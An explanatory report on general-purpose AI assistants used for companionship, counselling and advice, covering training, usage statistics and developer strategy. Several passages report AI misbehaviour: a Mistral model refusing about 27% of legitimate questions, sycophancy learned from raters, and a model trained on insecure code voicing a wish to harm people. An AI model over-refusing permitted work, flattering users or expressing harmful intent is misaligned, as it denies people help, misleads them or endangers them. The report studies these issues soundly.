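# General-purpose AI assistants as companions, counsellors and advisers: why one product covers so many uses, and what follows for safety

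## What is a general-purpose assistant, and in what sense is it broad?

A general-purpose AI assistant is a conversational program that its maker offers for any task a user brings, not for one stated use. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. In one night, the same person might ask such an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula, ask it to suggest a novel, describe a quarrel with a partner, and write again at three in the morning, unable to sleep. All four messages go into the same text box, and the same language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, answers them all. Otherwise, a colleague, a bookseller, a friend and perhaps a doctor would have dealt with them, and the person would have had different expectations of each one's competence and confidentiality. Each of these kinds of use is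 a domain, with its own aims, risks and professional norms.

Related products are marketed for narrower uses. A companion app simulates a friend, partner or character. Luka, for example, sells Replika as "the AI friend to do life with". A mental health chatbot offers support or exercises for a psychological problem. Woebot, for instance, took users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy in short conversations, and its maker explicitly presented it as neither a human nor a therapist. A recommender system produces the suggestions on a shopping or streaming site by ranking items for each user, usually based on what that user and similar users chose before.

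OpenAI describes ChatGPT much more loosely. *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) presents an assistant that helps people "think, write, and solve problems", and shows an input box labelled "Ask anything". OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* lists everyday tasks such as brainstorming, writing, studying, planning, maths and coding. The list doesn't mention comfort or company, but it doesn't exclude them either, since it ends with "and more".

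### Three kinds of breadth

The word "general" can describe the model, the product or its use, and the three can differ in breadth. The model's breadth is what the underlying system can do. The product's breadth is what the maker chooses to offer it for, as shown in marketing, settings and terms of use. Breadth of use is what people actually do with it. A bank that puts a general model behind its customer service window narrows the product without changing the model. Users who start confiding in a coding tool widen its use without needing the company's agreement.

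A count of companion products depends on whether it classifies them by what they prompt people to do or by what their models can do. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as an application that prompts users to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way. Yet its scan of 110 platforms includes seven general-purpose products, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they are capable of emotional conversation. Plain ChatGPT obviously has that capability, but it would hardly qualify under the paper's own definition.

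Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, compared branding with use directly. They surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and had them rank sixteen roles it might play, from 1 (lowest) to 16 (highest). Some of the average ranks were:

| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
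| Adviser | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

Branding clearly matters. Users saw ChatGPT mainly as an assistant and Replika mainly as a friend, and hardly any ChatGPT users ranked "partner" near the top. But "adviser" ranked high for both, and Replika's users ranked "assistant" level with "partner". In 30 follow-up interviews, some users described using Replika as a writing aid and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. The sample consists of heavy users, some of them from online fan groups, so it is evidence that the uses overlap but little evidence of how common the overlap is among ordinary users.

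Researchers use the term "affective use" for talking to an assistant for emotional or personal reasons, such as support, counselling, companionship, roleplay or relationship advice. Affective use need not be a problem, but the worry is that it may lead to emotional reliance, where a user's attachment to or dependence on an assistant harms them or crowds out other people.

Some users go further and build the companion themselves. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had done this with general-purpose models, adding features such as stored memories or timers that wake the program to send a message. Nine described the result as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. The researchers also read the code of eight open-source projects, four companions and four assistants. Both groups used the same mechanisms for memory and for starting contact,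 but configured them differently. Companion projects more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, while assistant projects stored what they needed to resume a task.

### How training produces a general model

The model's breadth comes first, and it begins with pretraining. Developers train the model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this simple task produces such varied skills. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly, a model needs something like the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants and is hiding. The model learns both abilities from predicting text, without developers choosing either as a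 feature.

That text has a great many authors, and it seldom carries labels for what any of them felt, believed or wanted. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore treats a pretrained model as a mixture of personas, a persona being the character that a model presents in its output. Write c for the text so far, y for a possible continuation and z for the unlabelled state of the speaker. In the usual notation for a mixture,

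p(y | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) · p(y | c, z)

The prediction is a weighted average over all the speakers who might have written c. A few demographic details in the prompt shift the weights but do not single out one person.

A pretrained model can already work as a crude assistant. If a developer gives it a transcript in which an assistant answers a user helpfully, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. Marks and colleagues cite an early set-up that needed only fourteen sample conversations.

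Developers then refine the result in post-training. OpenAI (2022) described this process in the post that introduced ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with data from InstructGPT, an earlier model for following written instructions, and trained the new model on them. The trainers also ranked several answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer, and then adjusted ChatGPT to score well on it, repeating the process several times. The same procedure can be used for any subject in which people can say which of two answers they prefer, from bug fixes to letters of condolence.

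The raters' tastes also shape the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. If raters also like being told they are right, the model can learn to tell users that they are. This is a common explanation of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

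Post-training also pulls the mixture towards one character. Developers want similar answers to the same prompt in a consistent voice, but *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models* notes that this makes the model less able to take on whatever personality the context suggests. Marks and colleagues, who take many of their examples from Anthropic's own Claude models, see the result as a single "Assistant" persona that developers have selected from the many in the training text and then fleshed out. As a result, training in one domain can affect behaviour in another. They cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code.

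Some evidence fits this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these directions were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still largely worked for steering the model's behaviour after post-training. The study covered only four traits. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that it may fit less well as post-training grows longer. Anthropic also says there that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. For affective use, this suggests that a warm manner is only partly a design choice, since a developer who wanted to avoid it would have to work against the model's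 default behaviour.

Two further layers sit on top of the trained model. A system prompt is text that a developer or business customer places before the conversation to set the role, tone and rules. It can bring back characters that post-training made rare. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a persona may hardly appear under the default prompt yet appear strongly when the system prompt asks for it. Memory is the product feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. With memory on, the quarrel from the ten o'clock conversation can affect the answer at three in the morning. Whether the default character also stays steady when a conversation turns personal is a separate, experimental question.

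### Why a narrow assistant takes extra work

Companies that build assistants from language models mostly start with a general model and narrow it later. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent system in any given domain tends to be a general one, and that "specialised" models are typically general models with some extra training.

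Michaud and colleagues use an artificial puzzle to suggest why a narrow skill might require broad training. Small neural networks had to work out whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros held an odd or an even number of ones. Four easy versions involved four positions each, and a hard version combined all sixteen. Of 40 networks that trained on the easy and hard versions together, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples. Of 40 that trained only on the hard version, none did. Presumably the networks in the mixed group learned the easy versions first and then combined the answers. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that a self-driving car does not need to read novels, so the result shows only that broad training is sometimes necessary for a narrow skill.

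It is also hard to remove skills cleanly from a general model after training. To keep one skill and delete another, the same team removed the neurons that mattered least for the first. A little retraining often brought back part of the second, because both skills were spread over the same neurons. A penalty that pushed the network towards fewer connections helped.

The cheaper method is to leave the model unchanged and restrict it with a system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, one of them a medical scheduler, that listed what each should and should not answer. It then put plainly unrelated exam questions to them. With three of the larger open models, the assistants answered an average of about 12% of the questions they should have refused, ranging from 30% for Llama-3.3 to 6% for Gemma-3 and under 1% for Qwen-3. Mistral's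 24-billion-parameter model refused almost every unrelated question, but also about 27% of the legitimate ones. These are models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Where a stray answer could hurt someone, a prompt alone gives little protection. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards Woebot's maker added when it tested a version that used a general language model. One classifier detected signs of intended harm and kept those messages from reaching the model. Another directed users back to the exercise when they went off topic. The prompt prohibited diagnosis and medical advice, Microsoft's content filter checked the traffic, and a last set of rules checked each reply for format and banned words before the user saw it. In a two-week trial with 160 adults,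 about half of whom had this version, staff reviewed 2,207 generated replies and found no breach of the rules, though one reply suggested to a hungover user that heavy drinking "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The company ran and graded its own trial, and excluded people at high risk of suicide. Even so, the safeguards give a fair idea of how much work it takes to keep a general model to one job.

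### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, had no general knowledge. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the mid-1960s. The program scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template and reassembled the pieces (Weizenbaum, 1966). It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" without any representation of hatred. Its rules sat in a separate, replaceable script, so it was in principle open to any subject, but the only serious scripts at the time imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a patient whose therapist asks about boats assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist is ignorant of boats.

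*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret and misinterpret a machine in conversation, not to make a chatbot or a therapist, and that its therapist script became famous by accident. People still confided in the program and wanted privacy for their sessions (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). So even the first chatbot's uses went beyond its maker's purpose.

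Later products were designed for people to confide in. Woebot appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Its rules-based version did not use a generative model to converse. Replika dates from the same year. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had first made bots that recommended restaurants and forecast the weather, and New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* reports that they all failed. After her best friend died in 2015, she fed his text messages into a bot, which attracted many users. By the time Rödder (2026) interviewed her for *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, there were more than 300 active companion apps.

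OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first sample conversation in the launch post is about a broken piece of code. In a post that day, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman wrote that the "same interface works for all of that", and he expected such models to matter for everyday dealings with computers. ChatGPT didn't need the therapist role that had hidden ELIZA's limitations, and people could use it both to ask about restaurants and to talk about grief.

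The product categories have been blurring since then. In April 2025 Woebot Health announced that it would retire its app on 30 June. In mid-July xAI, which makes the general-purpose assistant Grok, added companion characters to its app, as Qian and colleagues record.

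## How much are assistants used for support, companionship and advice?

Published estimates of affective use vary widely. In 2025 Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using Gen AI* ranked therapy and companionship first among a hundred uses of generative AI. That September, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Anthropic has published two figures for Claude, in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The highest percentage comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center.

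| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review | 2025 | Uses that people described online, mostly on Reddit | Therapy and companionship ranked first |
| Chatterji and colleagues | May 2024 to June 2025 | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% on relationships and personal reflection, 0.4% on games and roleplay |
| Anthropic | Published June 2025 | Claude conversations | 2.9% affective |
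| Anthropic | March and April 2026 | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | About 6% seeking personal guidance |
| Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center | May 2026 | US adults who use the internet | 27% had used AI for at least one of seven social or personal purposes |

Most of the disagreement comes from counting different units (messages, conversations, forum posts or people), and some comes from using different definitions.

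### What the companies' logs show

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from the logs of consumer accounts and took one message from each. An internal tool removed personal details, and then a language model, gpt-5-mini, assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Nobody on the team saw the text. To check the method, the researchers compared the model's classifications with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

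The 1.9% figure is a narrow count because each message gets only one category. A user might describe a quarrel with a partner, write again about being unable to sleep, then ask for help wording an apology, and see all of this as one conversation. The first message probably belongs under "Relationships and Personal Reflection". The second fits better under "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care", which the study treats as practical guidance, and the third would be personal writing.

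The researchers also sorted messages by intent, into asking, doing and expressing. "Expressing" covers statements that request neither information nor a task. These made up 11% of messages over the whole period, rising from just under 8% in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes them as usually involving personal reflection, exploration and play. Affective use would be several times larger than 1.9% if it included all of these messages, but many of them must have little to do with feelings, since about 9% of work-related messages also fell under "expressing". The category would presumably include a plain "thanks, that worked", for example.

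The sample also leaves out people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People may well be more likely to delete a conversation about an affair than one about a spreadsheet, in which case the true share is somewhat higher. The sampling method could also understate the share, because it takes one message from each conversation, so an eighty-message exchange about a divorce has the same weight as a single question about a recipe. The researchers reweighted the data to match each day's traffic, but that doesn't correct for conversation length. If personal conversations run longer than average, they make up more than 1.9% of all messages.

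Anthropic's 2025 study started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts and excluded those in which people used Claude to produce stories, blog posts or other content. A classifier then picked out affective conversations, which Anthropic defined as personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive. The definition covers interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Roleplay counted only if the user sent at least four messages. That left 131,484 conversations, most of them advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

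Anthropic's 2.9% is close to OpenAI's figure, but the definitions differ. Anthropic counted coaching, which can include job-search strategy, and its counselling group included some mental health professionals drafting clinical documents. Its human checkers also struggled to sort the conversations into clear categories. The very low figure for romantic roleplay is weak evidence of what people want from assistants in general, since Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it.

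Anthropic's 2026 figure of 6% can't be compared directly with the earlier 2.9%, because the second study measured something different. It counted conversations in which people wanted to know what they themselves should do, typically asking "Should I…?". This would include a question about whether to pay off a credit card, but not a message from someone who misses their mother and wants no advice. Anthropic filtered a million conversations for unique users, which left roughly 639,000, and its classifier found 37,657 requests for guidance among them. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Requests for relationship guidance were therefore about 0.7% of the filtered conversations.

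Those requests still matter for safety because many had high stakes. People asked about immigration routes, infant care, medication doses and debt. Some told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends, a professional or online sources. The rest may have had other support but not mentioned it.

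Other logs can give very different results. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) cites an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual roleplay was the second most common use. The logs were probably from WildChat, a dataset of conversations with a third party's chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. People who seek out such a site and agree to publish their chats are unlikely to resemble ordinary ChatGPT users. Company logs are better evidence of typical use, but outsiders cannot inspect them. OpenAI and Anthropic also both present their products as assistants, so they have little reason to want a high figure for companionship or sexual roleplay.

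Non-work use rose from 53% of consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and the work-related share kept falling until December 2025, according to OpenAI data in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). But non-work use includes recipes, homework and holiday plans. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in August 2026, and that making and analysing images and other media was the fastest-growing. Such figures leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding product Codex, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so affective use would be a smaller share of all use of OpenAI's models.

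### Why forum posts produce a different ranking

In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) defends the method behind the Harvard Business Review ranking, which he compiled. He collects what people write about AI in public without being asked, a method he calls social listening. In the 2025 edition, each use has a score out of ten for reach and another for usefulness. Therapy and companionship scored 9 for reach and 7 for usefulness, according to an extract on the blog New Savanna (*Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI*, 2025).

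The extract includes four of the posts behind the entry. Only one is a first-hand account, by a person with a brain injury who describes talking to an assistant every day for help with memory, meals and family shame. Of the other three, one suggests building an app for lonely people, one predicts that rejected lovers will turn to AI copies of the person who turned them down, and one mentions a thread about other people's use. Four posts are too few to judge the whole data set, but they suggest that some of the material discusses AI companionship without being evidence of it.

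Zao-Sanders explains that therapy and companionship ranked first with only about 4% of his data because he had divided it among well over a hundred uses. He concludes that the gap with OpenAI's 1.9% is small and that the difference in methods explains it. He is right that the two studies' results differ much less than the headlines suggested. But his figure is a share of the uses people write about, while OpenAI's is a share of the messages they send, so their closeness may be a coincidence. People are more likely to post on Reddit about a use that moved or alarmed them than about a routine one, such as converting ounces into grams.

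Zao-Sanders sees this bias as partly a strength, because readers can see from forums which uses people feel strongly about, and anonymity lets people admit things they would otherwise hide. His example is the news stories about "AI psychosis", which described episodes too rare to show up in a percentage but very serious for the few people who had them.

The next edition, Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026*, drew on far more material. It identified 12,637 uses in nearly 50,000 records and added LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube as sources. Therapy and companionship again came first, and relationship advice came seventh. The result therefore does not depend on Reddit alone, although all these sites over-represent uses that people find worth posting about.

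Even in forums devoted to AI companions, many posts are not about the writer's own experience. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used several language models to code 5,504 posts from eight such communities on Reddit. Only 45% were about the user's own relationship with a bot, although his search terms favoured the language of relationships and attachment. A third of the posts about the writer's own bot contained no emotional language from the user, compared with 85% of the posts about bots in general. Counting every post in these forums as a case of companionship would more than double the true number.

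### What people say when asked

The Elon figure comes from a survey of people rather than from their messages. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users aged 18 or over between 18 and 22 May 2026, and matched the sample down to 4,031 to make it resemble the population. It then asked those who used language models at least occasionally whether they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes: to amuse or entertain themselves, to share thoughts and experiences, for advice on personal matters, for companionship when lonely, to discuss feelings, to roleplay situations they might face, or for romantic chat. The survey classed anyone who chose at least one as an "AI companion user", and 1,000 of these users answered the remaining questions.

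The first purpose is by far the loosest. Under this definition, someone who had only asked ChatGPT for a comic limerick would count as a companion user. Entertainment was also the most common of the seven purposes, at 66% of the group, followed by advice on personal matters at 38%, discussing feelings at 32%, use when lonely at 20% and romantic chat at 9%. Among all adult internet users, that is roughly 10% for personal advice, 5% for use when lonely and just over 2% for romantic chat. The share of adult internet users with some plainly personal use therefore lies between about 10% and 27%.

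The wording of the questions also affected the answers. While 20% chose loneliness from the list of purposes, 38% of the same group agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Half agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, compared with the 32% who picked discussing feelings from the list. People tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, which may explain part of the gap. Some may also not think of a chat as "for" loneliness until a question suggests it.

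Attachment varied widely within the group. Thirty-one per cent considered their chatbot a friend, 53% did not, and 15% found the relationship more complicated. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. Most would rather talk to friends and family, and only 11% preferred AI. But 39% had told it things they would not tell other people, and only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private. Thirty-five per cent found that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 15% that it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality.

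The great majority of these people used general-purpose assistants. In the six months before the survey, 83% had used ChatGPT and 64% Gemini, while 8% had used Character.AI. The survey recruited people who used language models such as ChatGPT, so it may have missed some who use only a companion app. Even so, a policy covering only companion apps would miss most of the social and personal use that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found.

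None of these percentages describes teenagers. OpenAI's sample excludes users who say they are under 18, Anthropic offers Claude.ai only to adults, and the Elon survey covered only adults. The closest evidence concerns young adults. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages, and only about 23% of that group's messages were related to work. In the Elon survey, companion use was about as common among people aged 30 to 49 (38%) as among those aged 18 to 29 (36%), but it was lower among people aged 50 to 64 (17%) and those 65 and older (14%).

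### How a third of people can send 2% of the messages

A large share of people can use an assistant for personal matters even if those matters make up a small share of messages. Suppose that 100 people each send an assistant 100 messages in a month, 10,000 in all. Thirty-three of them send six personal messages each, and all the other messages are about work, cooking or homework. The personal messages number 33 × 6 = 198, or just under 2% of the total. A survey would find that about a third of users talk to the assistant about personal matters, while an analysis of the logs would find that about 2% of messages are personal.

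If everyone sends the same number of messages, the rule is simply

share of messages that are personal = share of people with any personal use × average personal share of their messages

which here gives 0.33 × 0.06 ≈ 0.02. The assistant's ability to do so many other things makes the second factor small. On a companion app, where people have less reason to ask about spreadsheets, the same amount of confiding would produce a much higher percentage.

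The same 2% could also come from two of the 100 people sending only personal messages, 200 in total, while the other 98 send none. Those two may be seriously dependent, whereas the first group consists of many people who confide a little. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a log study that reports only the share of messages. Anthropic acknowledges that it did no analysis by user, which makes emotional dependency hard to study. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. That is closer to the first pattern, but a product with hundreds of millions of users almost certainly has people of both kinds.

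Even a small share of ChatGPT's messages is a large number. In June 2025 people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on its consumer plans. Of these, 1.9%, or some 50 million, concerned relationships or personal reflection, and about 10 million more were for games and roleplay. Zao-Sanders puts the total at some 20 billion messages a week by late 2025, which at the same share would mean 54 million messages a day about relationships or personal reflection. If the share has held, the daily number is probably higher now, since OpenAI counted more than a billion users by August 2026.

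It is much less certain how many people sent those messages, since the same total could come from fifty million people sending one each or one million sending fifty each. A developer deciding what most users want could fairly take the 1.9% figure as a reason to put writing and information first. But to estimate how many people an assistant could hurt in personal conversations, it is more useful to know how many people have them and how much each person relies on the assistant.

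### How personal use begins

Many people who confide in an assistant started using it for something else. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 15 heavy ChatGPT users. Thirteen treated it mainly as an assistant or productivity tool, but about a third of the 15 had also come to use it as a confidant or counsellor, often after some upheaval. A 37-year-old man began by asking it general medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later turned to it for emotional support as well. A 23-year-old who had moved to a new city and felt isolated said that it helped him "like a counselor".

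An assistant that is always available and does not seem to judge can appeal to people for both practical help and emotional support. One manager asked ChatGPT questions because he was too embarrassed to admit at work that he didn't know something. Another man valued being able to ask "but why?" for twelve hours a day, which no person would tolerate. Someone who uses an assistant to learn a job might later use it to discuss a marriage for the same reasons. But many of the ChatGPT users resisted emotional use, some because they feared becoming dependent and others because they thought an AI could not return their feelings.

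Anthropic noticed that in longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had not come for that. The company gives no rate for this. In conversations with more than fifty messages from the user, it found people working through trauma and conflicts at work, but also collaborating on creative projects and discussing AI consciousness. Length alone is therefore a poor sign that someone has formed a bond.

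People tend to bring more kinds of task to the same product over a period of months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every kind of task a person had ever tried, so it can only go up. It also doesn't show whether the new tasks were personal, but it is consistent with people gradually discovering what a general assistant can be used for.

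The best-known evidence for bonds that grow out of practical use comes from Reddit. Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, an adults-only forum with more than 27,000 members. They collected its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify them on 19 questions. The partner was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika's users have their own forum, which must account for some of the difference.

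The paper's figures support a weaker claim than its abstract, which presents AI companionship as emerging through functional use rather than deliberate seeking. Only 16.7% of the posts, about 250, mention how the relationship began. In 10.2% of all posts the writer had not intended it, and in 6.5% the writer had sought a companion, comfort or something similar. So about six in ten of the posts that give an origin describe an unplanned relationship. But the relationship grew out of practical use in only 6.6% of all posts, about the same share as those where the writer sought it. Most of the other unplanned relationships began with entertainment or curiosity.

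Even those proportions should be read with some caution, because when the researchers repeated the sorting with a second model, GPT-5-nano, the two models agreed only moderately. The posts are also people's own accounts, written for a community that is often ridiculed. Members often stress that they were not looking for an AI partner, and the researchers suggest that this helps them appear as rational people who happened to fall in love. One poster, who opened an account "to see what all the fuss was about", describes adding emoji, then pleases and thank-yous, then endearments, and finally a name. Another describes months of poetry and problem-solving before any romance. These accounts are believable, but we can't tell from them how often practical use leads to attachment, because the many people who used ChatGPT in the same ways and felt nothing have no reason to post there.

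In a quarter of posts, members described a clear net benefit to their lives, and in 3% a net harm. They acknowledged emotional dependency in 9.5% of posts and mentioned suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. Top-ranked posts in a supportive forum are likely to overstate the benefits, and people whose relationships ended badly may have left.

About one post in six was about changes to the underlying model. Many of these were about OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. Some members described grief after the change and felt that their partner had become a stranger. Manoli and colleagues recount that OpenAI temporarily restored the older model after widespread complaints. People who form a bond with a general-purpose assistant depend on a product that its developer keeps revising for hundreds of millions of other users, most of whom want help with writing.

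## Why do developers build one assistant for everything?

The largest developers have mostly kept adding uses to a single assistant, although selling a coding tool, a tutor and a companion separately would let them revise each product without disturbing users of the others. A single assistant spreads the cost of an expensive model across many uses, gives people more reasons to come back, and lets the product collect more information about each of them. It may also help a company become the first place people turn with a question. Some uses are unplanned, because people can type whatever is on their mind. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

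### OpenAI's plan for a "super assistant"

The most detailed account of one company's thinking comes from a confidential OpenAI document, its plan for ChatGPT in the first half of 2025. The plan became an exhibit in spring 2025, when a court heard arguments about remedies in the US Justice Department's successful 2020 lawsuit against Google over its monopoly in online search. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025), a list of the trial exhibits, records it as "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", dated 2 December 2024.

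In those six months, OpenAI intended to start turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant". According to the main passage, reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone*, the assistant "knows you, understands what you care about", and would help with anything that a trustworthy, emotionally intelligent person with a computer could do. OpenAI called it an "entity" because it would adapt to each user and be available everywhere, including by phone, email and inside other companies' products such as Apple's Siri.

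OpenAI also described the assistant's skills as T-shaped, a term managers use for employees who know a little about many subjects and a lot about one. The bar of the T stands for tedious daily tasks, such as finding a home, contacting a lawyer, joining a gym, buying gifts and sending emails. The stem stands for deep expertise in tasks that most people find impossible, starting with coding. Nothing legible in the list concerns grief or loneliness, although Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed* quotes a broader vision for ChatGPT, "to help you with all of your life".

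According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, OpenAI named other chatbots, such as Claude, Gemini and Copilot, as its near-term rivals. In the "broader game" it added search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people". In the ordinary language of business strategy, these all compete, because someone with a worrying rash can ask ChatGPT, search the web or ring a sister who is a nurse. The wording is equally compatible with a wish to replace friends and a wish to save people a call to a travel agent. Whatever the motive, someone who asks ChatGPT instead of their sister has one less conversation with her.

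Redactions hide the rest of the "deep" expertise, what OpenAI thought it should "keep an eye on" as it reached less engaged users, and the methods behind two planned "moats", lasting advantages that were supposed to raise daily use. OpenAI clearly wanted people to use ChatGPT every day, but how it meant to achieve that is unknown, and some methods would carry a much greater risk of emotional reliance than others. The name of the rival that OpenAI feared most is also redacted. The Decoder guesses xAI, while Tom's Guide and Laptop Mag's *An internal OpenAI doc reveals exactly how ChatGPT may become your "super-assistant"* (2025) guess Meta, because the missing word is short.

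The document states aims rather than results. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025) reported that Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, testified in April 2025 that the super assistant was still an aspiration and that he did not use the term publicly. OpenAI has used it publicly, though, in the subtitle of its introductory webinar, *ChatGPT 101*. Turley also told the court that he had meant to inspire his team when he wrote that ChatGPT had "what we need to win". When the six months were nearly over, Futurism (2025) judged that the product did not yet have the abilities OpenAI's leadership had in mind.

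### Sharing the cost of a model

Economists speak of economies of scope when one firm can supply several things together more cheaply than separate firms could supply them. Let F be the cost of developing a model, n the number of uses that share it, and c the yearly cost of running each use. Then each use has to bear

F/n + c

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and each use costs $100 million a year to run. A company with one use has to recover $1.1 billion from it in the first year, while a company with five uses has to recover $300 million from each. These numbers are invented, but the sums investors put up suggest that the real development cost is very large. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, according to Law360, and TechRadar's *OpenAI doesn't just want to answer your questions* puts a later round at $122 billion. Pretraining also produces many skills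 at once, so a model that is good at coding can also discuss a divorce.

This is a good explanation of why companies build general models, but a weaker one of why they sell general products, because ten separate apps could share one model and its cost just as well. A specialist developer doesn't even need to pay F, since it can rent a larger developer's model or use an open one.

A single product does save money on other things, such as advertising, customer support and persuading people to install something new. But each answer still uses computing power, so a user who pays a flat fee, or nothing, and talks for three hours every evening costs the company more than one who asks for a recipe. OpenAI seems to have had this tension in mind when it warned in the strategy document that "growth and revenue won't line up forever". It planned to build up demand in the first half of 2025 before testing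 new sources of revenue in the second. In the short run, then, OpenAI was pursuing breadth to grow, and the savings could come later.

### Habit and memory

Most of the chores on OpenAI's list are rare. Few people look for a home or a lawyer more than once every few years, and no one forms a habit around a product they need that seldom. Together, however, rare needs add up. Suppose a person needs each of ten kinds of help on one day in ten, and that the needs arise independently. An app for one of them would be useful on 10% of days. An assistant for all ten would be useful on

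1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of days. That is often enough for a habit, and once people have the habit they may try the assistant for an eleventh purpose too.

OpenAI found that people's use of ChatGPT grew over their first six months. This fits the account but doesn't establish cause, because people who like a product will use it more and also try more things with it, even if neither leads to the other. A proper test would offer a narrower assistant to randomly chosen users and count how many stayed, but no developer has published one.

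A company that judges its assistant by daily use has a reason to welcome personal conversations, whether or not it planned for them, because they can become a habit. A person who needs a lawyer once in ten years may want to talk about their day every evening.

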